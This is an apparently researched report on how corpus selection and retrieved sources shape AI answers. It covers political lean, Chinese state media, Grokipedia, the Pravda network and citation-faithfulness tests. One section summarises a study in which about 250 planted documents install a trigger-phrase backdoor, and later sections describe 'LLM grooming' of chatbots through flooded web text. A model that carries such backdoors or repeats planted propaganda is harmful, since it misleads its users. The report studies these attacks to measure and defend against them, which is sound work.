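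*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that a corpus selected by a classifier trained on Wikipedia resembles Wikipedia, including its viewpoint, less than one might expect. In its experiments, classifiers improved a corpus mainly by removing poor text, and the text they kept did not closely resemble the good examples used to train them. They also picked up irrelevant features. One classifier's scores depended partly on document length, and this bias disappeared only when the researchers retrained the classifier with shorter bad examples.

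Recent filters still judge form far more than content. In *CuraWeb* (2026), the main reason for rejecting a page was garbled or broken text, not factual errors or poor opinions. But form varies with subject. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), standard rules designed for ordinary prose would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in the science, code and mathematics web pages that ended up in the model's training data. The model's developers avoided this by sorting pages by subject and then filtering each subject separately. The same approach might protect writing in a dialect or by a religious community, but only if the developer knows to look for it.

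### Political text in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political balance that remains after filtering. They took large samples from the corpora of three open models and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
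|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

At least 93% of the documents in each corpus were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, most of all in the fine-tuning data. The true gap may be wider, because when the classifier was tested on news articles labelled by people, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

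Three of the pretraining and midtraining corpora also contained more news articles from left-leaning publishers than from right-leaning ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for FineWeb, however, show slightly more text from strongly partisan outlets on the right than on the left. They excluded moderately partisan outlets and studied a different corpus, so both results could be correct.

To find out whether models share the lean of their corpora, Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state:

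$$\text{stance} = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

Here $s$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $o$ is the number that oppose it. The score runs from -1 to 1. The remedy archive, with 800 passages in favour and 200 against, would score 0.6. The researchers scored the models by having them respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each, in different wordings. The correlation between a corpus's scores and its model's scores averaged 0.88.

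That correlation rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora resembled one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. So a model's scores would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never trained on. The result fits the idea that models absorb their corpora's politics, but it can't separate the effect of a model's own corpus from the effects of other things these models have in common. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, not proof of causation.

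The paper also concludes that curation does little to change a corpus's political direction, though it may change how strongly the corpus leans. The two least curated corpora, The Pile and RefinedWeb, differed from Olmo 3's two mainly on foreign and economic policy. But the four corpora are separate collections from different years, so comparing the same pages before and after filtering would be a better test.

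### Chinese state media

Governments can influence a corpus at an earlier stage, by supplying articles to newspapers and removing criticism from the web. State-owned outlets also don't need subscribers to survive, which may be why many have no paywall. The most thorough evidence that this affects AI models comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which contains six studies, five of them about China.

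The team first searched for government-written text in CulturaX, an open corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared its documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A program counted the five-word sequences that two documents shared, and treated the pair as a match if the overlap reached a level at which human readers generally suspected copying.

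About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was between 3.28% and 23.98% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, depending on which one, and close to the overall rate among those that mention football or the weather. The matched documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, or by 12 to 1 counting copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded the state media's own websites would miss most of this text.

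Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for traces of the articles. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese text, and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often, even though the state phrases were harder to predict by the team's measure. The models had very probably trained on this language, but having memorized a phrase doesn't mean that a model has adopted its viewpoint.

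The next study tested the effect on viewpoint directly by continuing the pretraining of copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, or ordinary web documents from CulturaX. The team then fine-tuned each version the same way in English and asked it 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government, so a score of 50% would mean no difference.

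After 6,400 scripted articles, the trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and part from the scripts. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy and not an autocracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text answered that it is an autocracy. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese.

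The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese before, so there was little earlier Chinese text to offset the new articles. The articles also came near the end of training, and text seen late tends to be retained better. The team got supporting results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, since they don't know how commercial developers train their models.

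If commercial models absorb the viewpoint of Chinese state media mainly through Chinese text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt had used. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked the answer from the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

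When AI models judged the answers, the figure for questions about China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models' answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but none showed a clear preference on the United States or Britain. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

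Finally, the team looked beyond China to 37 countries whose main language has at least 70% of its speakers living there, so that the country's own media are likely to supply much of the text about its politics. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government relative to the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight tilt the other way. The result held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China instead, so it is unlikely to come from a general tendency to be positive in certain languages.

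Waight and colleagues write that "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons other than government scripts, and countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways. Together, the evidence is much stronger, because the experiment with Llama 2 shows that the text can have this effect and the memorised phrases show that commercial models were trained on it. But English text has its own slant, so a difference between the English and Chinese answers can't show which is more accurate or more representative.

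The models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues later repeated three of the studies with current models on a companion website, and the main results held. The newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was -0.89.

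The governments may not have intended to influence commercial models so far, since they were presumably writing for human readers. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a reason to publish with AI models in mind, as critics accuse the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites of doing.

### China's rules for training text

China also regulates how its own AI developers select training text. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It required developers to check every source before collecting from it, and to reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy information". They then had to check the collected text against the same limit.

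A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (in English, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps both checks. It also specifies how an assessor should check the text after filtering. People must examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. Keyword searches or classifiers must cover at least 10% of the data and pass at least 98% of that portion.

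Content in 29 categories counts towards the limit. Some categories, such as pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy, would be familiar to developers elsewhere. Others are openly political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated a draft of a companion standard on training data, says the standard treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem.

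The 5% limit applies to a source as a whole, and a source can be an entire website. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles fall into the forbidden categories, a developer has to reject the other 94% too, including sports reports and recipes. If the figure is 4%, the developer can keep the newspaper and filter out the forbidden articles. The rule therefore removes much more than the criticism, and gives developers a reason to avoid outlets that often publish it.

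Chance also affects the result, because the standard sets no sample size for this check. Suppose a developer examines 100 random articles and rejects the source if more than five are unacceptable. A newspaper would fail about 21% of the time if 4% of all its articles were unacceptable, and would pass about 18% of the time if 8% were.

The 2024 document also banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The 2025 standard's sections on choosing and filtering sources do not repeat this ban, but they tell developers to combine foreign and domestic text in "reasonable" proportions. The standard's translators at CSET say in their introduction that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

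It is also unclear how much these rules change the models. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions. But the rules cover a model's answers as well as its training text, so the difference could come from the choice of corpus, from later fine-tuning or from both.

### A few hundred documents

One type of harm from unwanted text doesn't depend on the text's share of the corpus, so the reasoning behind a 5% limit doesn't apply to it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested the effect of deliberately planting documents in a pretraining corpus (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a particular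 phrase, called a trigger. Otherwise, the model behaved normally.

The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and gave the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. About 250 planted documents were enough to produce the fault at every size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard corpus and only 0.00016% in the largest model's. The fault was about equally strong in both, so the number of planted documents mattered rather than their share of the corpus. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted fault. All these models are small by current standards, so the result may not extend to the largest ones.

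Next-token prediction may explain this. The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model never learns a different continuation from ordinary text, however much of it there is. But when planted documents express an opinion on a familiar subject, the model also learns from everything else written about it. If 250 planted documents praise a remedy and 250 others criticise it, the model learns from an even split. If 24,750 others criticise it, the planted documents make up 1% of those on the subject.

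Experiments by Graf and colleagues support this distinction, at least for well-known subjects. They added short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When these texts made up 0.1% of all tokens, the models' preference for the favoured company rose by about 20 percentage points. After ordinary chat fine-tuning, the two largest models kept only 1 to 3 points of that shift.

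The lowest dose allows a rough comparison with the gibberish experiment. For the largest of these models, it was about 520,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. That dose moved the preference by 11 points before fine-tuning and about 2 points after, whereas a similar amount of text reliably planted the gibberish fault. But Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained gibberish models through chat fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which effect would survive it better.

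A triggered fault is also harder to find than a changed opinion, which can show up whenever somebody asks about the subject. Ordinary tests will miss the fault unless a tester happens to use the trigger. The two are probably less distinct for obscure subjects such as the herbal remedy, where there is little other text to outweigh the planted documents.

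## What do deployed systems that draw on selected sources tell their users?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew which texts they had given a model, but outsiders usually see only a finished product's answers and the links beside them. A few owners have limited their system to a narrow set of sources. General chatbots such as ChatGPT search the open web, so their sources can change from month to month without notice to users.

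### Xi Jinping Thought

In 2024, a research institute under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced a model built partly on Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine of the country's leader. The model used seven databases, according to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. Six were mostly about information technology and came from the regulator. The seventh held the doctrine, whose 14 principles include the absolute power of the Communist Party. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* described the model as based largely on the doctrine. Both descriptions could be true, because the doctrine's database could hold any share of the text.

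The institute said it mainly wanted to demonstrate uses of AI in cybersecurity and IT research. It launched the model for internal use, to outline reports, summarise information and translate between Chinese and English. The regulator defended the choice of texts, arguing that a professional and authoritative corpus ensures professional answers. A narrow corpus can keep out some unwanted material, but an answer that is faithful to a political doctrine can still be false.

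The regulator's magazine said users could choose which category of "knowledge base" to query. This sounds more like retrieval than training, although news reports said the model was trained on the databases. If it was retrieval, a user who selected the doctrine would at least know where the answer came from.

The Independent called the model a stark reminder of the ideological limits on Chinese AI, and described it as the latest of several official efforts to spread Xi's ideas. An earlier effort was Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose articles Waight and colleagues matched to documents in an open training corpus.

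### Truth Search AI

Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Truth Social, launched a test version of Truth Search AI in August 2025. Perplexity, a company with its own AI search engine, supplies the technology. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* describes how reporters put the same seven questions to Truth Social's tool and to Perplexity's public website. They asked, for example, why Donald Trump was impeached, whether he lost the 2020 election and whether the new *Naked Gun* film is good.

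Truth Social's AI tool cited Fox News most often in every answer, and sometimes cited nothing else. Its other sources were Fox Business, *The Washington Times* and *The Epoch Times*. Perplexity's website cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and *Politico*. The two tools had no sources in common, but most of their answers were generally similar.

One likely reason is that outlets with opposite politics still agree on many basic facts, such as the charges in an impeachment. Retrieved sources also tend to matter less for famous events, which the underlying model will have learned about in training. Seven questions are too few to show how often the answers differ, and Axios did not define "similar". Axios was also in a legal dispute with Trump Media, which had sued it and other news organisations for defamation in 2023.

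A Perplexity spokesperson told Axios that any limit on sources would come from Truth Social. Perplexity lets all its business customers customise their sources, which it had described as one of their top requests. Trump Media didn't mention a restriction in its announcement, gave no reasons for its selection, and did not respond to Axios. Users could see which outlets the tool linked to but had to work out for themselves which were missing.

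### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles, almost the whole site, within days of its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The average cosine similarity between passages in articles with the notice and their Wikipedia counterparts was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for articles without it. Some articles without the notice also matched Wikipedia word for word, including one on an Indian power station that had the same typing error.

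Two texts with a similarity of 0.77 can still differ greatly. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law's analysis for the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, found that Grokipedia pages had an average similarity of about 0.62 even to Wikipedia pages picked at random.

The two encyclopedias differ more in their sources. Wikipedia's editors rate 880 frequently discussed websites on a scale from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis applied those ratings to the sources both encyclopedias cite.

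| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

This comparison favours Wikipedia, because its editors wrote the ratings and discourage each other from citing lower-rated sites. Grokipedia's articles are also longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a low-rated one. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with high-scoring sites receiving 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never did. However, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Triedman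 disclosed working part-time as a contractor for Wikipedia's commercial arm and said the study was independent of it.

In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts, drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. The Grokipedia versions were much longer and had fewer references per word. They fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia in meaning and style and the other sharply different. In the second group, the news media that Grokipedia often cited were further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art. A newspaper's politics are only indirect evidence of the politics of an article that cites it, since the citation may support a non-political fact such as a football score.

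### Biographies of politicians

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the text itself. It compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and of 1,614 in November. A classifier for political text estimated the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that they support liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second, so a higher figure is more conservative.

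In February, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans, by 0.126 on average. The average difference was only 0.001 for Democrats and 0.002 across 98,013 biographies of all kinds of people, so Grokipedia's biographies do not lean further right overall.

The researchers then compared the differences with how each politician had voted in Congress. They used a standard score that runs from about -1 for the most liberal voting records to 1 for the most conservative. For the 1,022 politicians with a score, the difference between the encyclopedias roughly followed a straight line:

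$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{voting score}$$

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. Their formula supports the stretching, since it moves a conservative with a score of 0.5 to the right by about 0.18 and a strong liberal with a score of -0.6 to the left by about 0.07. The shift is zero at a score of about -0.3, which helps to explain why Democrats as a group barely moved. But the formula also moves a politician at the exact centre to the right by 0.067.

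A comparison of biographies found no sign that Grokipedia gave special treatment to Musk's allies. Those of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races.

It is unclear how much of the stretching is bias. Both encyclopedias report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's, though the added phrase could fairly describe DeWine's record. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish describing a position from supporting it, and that someone would have to label individual sentences to tell the two apart.

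### Citations of Grokipedia

When a chatbot cites Grokipedia, one AI model is relying on text that another wrote. In January 2026, journalists at *The Guardian* asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions and counted nine citations of Grokipedia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. The citations appeared in answers about less familiar subjects, such as Iran's political institutions and the ownership of foundations, but not in answers about the HIV epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol.

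Some answers also had worse problems than a doubtful link. One made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about the Iranian state's ties to the telephone company MTN-Irancell. Another repeated discredited claims about Sir Richard Evans, a historian who testified against a Holocaust denier. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters.

The test shows that such citations happen, but a dozen questions chosen by journalists can't show how often. The marketing firm Profound put Grokipedia's share at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. In early 2026, Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia across several AI products. Law's figures come from Ahrefs's own database of prompts and answers, so they may not match what real users ask.

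Later figures suggest a steep decline in citations of Grokipedia. *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, by the search-marketing company Stan Ventures, estimates that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, cited the site about 1,000 times a day on 10 January 2026 and 132 times on 1 April. ChatGPT's citations fell from about 26 a day to none by the end of February. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Law's, because at 26 a day for 75 days ChatGPT would have cited Grokipedia only about 2,000 times, yet Law named it as one of the two largest contributors to the total of 356,200. The two counts must measure different things, and the direction of the trend is more credible than either total.

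Stan Ventures attributes the decline to Google, which lowered Grokipedia's search rankings over the same months. This explanation is plausible for AI Overviews, which rely heavily on Google's search results. A change in those rankings can therefore add a source to an AI answer or remove one, and the user has no way of knowing.

Grokipedia has also gone out of date. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that its system for reviewing edits had halted. None of its six million articles had changed since 24 April, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. A chatbot that cited one of these articles about a current event in August would have been using text at least three months old.

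### The Pravda network

Grokipedia is open about who publishes it, whereas many of the Pravda network's roughly 150 websites look like separate local or national news outlets. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are really meant for software. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that AI models will repeat it.

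NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested the network's influence in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked each chatbot about each claim once neutrally, once as if it were true, and once in a way meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in the rest. For example, when asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, six of the ten treated the ban as real, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

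An ordinary user would get false answers less than a third of the time, because every question in the audit was about a known falsehood and a third of the prompts were malicious. The audit also gives only limited evidence that the Pravda network caused the errors. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases, a chatbot may have found the claim in the outlets the network copies from, or accepted the premise of a leading question. The chatbots in the audit cited 92 Pravda articles, far fewer than the 3.6 million that NewsGuard wrote were now part of the output of Western AI systems.

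A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test and found far less repetition. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt four times into each of four chatbots from Manchester and from Bern.

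| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the false claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the false claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ mainly on how often the chatbots repeated a false claim, and much less on how often the network appeared. Some of the difference in failure rates must come from the prompts and from how caveats were scored. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting claims as failures even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. The second criticism is only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a refutation, while one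 that repeated it with a warning counted as a failure.

Their own figure is also a poor measure of the general error rate, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and a few different prompts could have changed the result considerably. Rates also varied between chatbots. Gemini produced about two thirds of the 21 false answers, while Copilot produced almost all the links to the network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

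### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 answers that linked to the network came from the narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or those modelled on obscure Pravda stories, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

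If medical journals have never discussed a herbal remedy, a search for it will return enthusiasts' newsletters because there is little else to find. This can happen even if nobody planted the newsletters for AI models to retrieve.

But deliberate planting and data voids are compatible explanations. Anyone who floods the web with text will have the most success where few others have written, so a partly successful campaign would also produce the pattern in the 34 answers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An analysis published by Lawfare argues the opposite, that state-backed outlets often imitate legitimate news and optimise it for search engines mainly to influence AI models.

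NewsGuard cites the network's huge output and tiny readership as evidence that its publishers intend to influence AI models. It also cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues caution that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Neither audit can show how much the network has affected the models' training, because a link in an answer shows only that the chatbot retrieved a page, and a false claim without a link could have come from the model's weights or from the wording of the prompt.

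Users rarely learned what the Pravda network was. Of the 30 answers that linked to it without supporting a false claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes ChatGPT and Gemini using the network's content without mentioning its ties to Russia, even when they cited reports documenting those ties.

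### Partisan sites styled as local news

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit of American "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions based on the sites' recent coverage of the midterm elections. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, of which 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, according to the analysts' article in *Politico Magazine*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source cited in the text itself, although other sources were listed at the end. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a source was partisan.

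Because the questions came from the sites' own stories, the 48.2% applies only to subjects those sites had covered. Answers to random questions about the elections would probably cite them much less often. The audit also counted a citation as a failure whether or not the answer was false or one-sided. Despite Slashdot's headline, the result therefore measures sourcing and disclosure, not how much misinformation voters received.

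ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other five chatbots in between. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so that is 17 answers compared with seven, and most of the smaller gaps are only a few answers. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The analysts say this may reflect how often the sites publish more than any political bias in the chatbots, since the left-leaning sites posted far more.

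A link with a newspaper's name gives readers little warning that the source is partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives two examples from Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet that reported on both, had to explain that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*.

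NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem. As Novaknown points out, it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Other researchers could easily check the number of links, but that number depends partly on the 12 sites NewsGuard chose and the questions it wrote.

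## How is an answer checked against its sources?

Evaluators check an answer against its sources by comparing each claim with the text of the linked page, because the link itself shows only which page the system found. This comparison measures whether the page supports the answer, which is called faithfulness, but not whether the claims are true.

### Claims and citations

An evaluator, either a person or a language model, first splits the answer into single claims. The sentence "The remedy comes from a root and relieves joint pain" contains two, and a passage about the plant might support only one. The evaluator then searches the retrieved passages for the text each claim relies on and decides whether that text supports the claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's faithfulness score.

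*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this that works on whole sentences. The judge, a small version of GPT-5, copies out every piece of source text that might support a sentence. A program checks that the copied words appear in the source, so the judge can't use invented evidence. The judge then passes the sentence only if the pieces together support all of it.

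Readers usually check an answer by following its citations, so evaluators also test whether the passage cited for each claim supports it. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both measures to ALCE, a test that Gao and colleagues published in 2023.

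Suppose a system using the herbal remedy archive gives an answer with these five claims:

| Claim | Do the retrieved passages support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy comes from a root | Yes | Yes |
| People take it twice a day | Yes | Yes |
| Most readers of one newsletter felt less pain | Yes | Yes |
| One trial enrolled forty patients | Yes | No, the citation leads to a passage about doses |
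| Most doctors recommend it | No | No citation |

The retrieved passages support four of the five claims, so the answer is 80% faithful. The cited passages support three of the five, so citation recall, the share of claims that are correctly cited, is 60%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 75%. Adding an irrelevant citation to the last claim would lower precision to 60% and leave recall unchanged.

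Many sentences have partial support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave these half a point:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of sentences}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{number of citations}}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the cited passage fully supports sentence $i$, 0.5 if it partly supports it, and 0 if it doesn't support it or if there is no citation. The formulas assume that the evaluator checks at most one citation per sentence. If the newsletter in the example only partly supported its claim, recall would fall to 50% and precision to 62.5%.

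The gap between 80% and 60% matters to developers because an invented claim and a misplaced citation need different fixes. Hirsch and colleagues separated these errors in "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, summarise what they find and pass their notes to a main agent that writes a long report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the main agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes did not fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that never had one.

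Errors were much rarer when an agent had only one document to summarise. In the three systems Hirsch and colleagues tested, such agents made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the items checked. The AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62.0%.

A passage can also be too short to judge. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024) built a question-answering tool for national climate laws and policies, described in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*. Their experts found that passages with wording such as "the minister is responsible for" often didn't show which minister the law meant. The team scored retrieval separately from writing, which is useful because an answer can be faithful to a passage that is irrelevant to the question.

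### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2024, is one of the best-known tests of faithfulness. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as a test of whether long answers stay accurate to a document in the prompt while following the user's request. People wrote the requests, which ask a model to summarise or rewrite a document or to answer questions about it. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document.

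The test has no retriever, so it measures only how a model uses the document it is given. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether each response keeps to the document, and the score is the average of their verdicts. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The judges also fail evasive responses, because a model could otherwise score well by giving almost no information. An example is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons.

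Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced these judges in a second version of the test, which they made part of a larger suite. The suite also includes questions about images, questions that require web search and questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The table shows seven of the 15 models in the first results.

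| Model | Keeping to a document | Answering from stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
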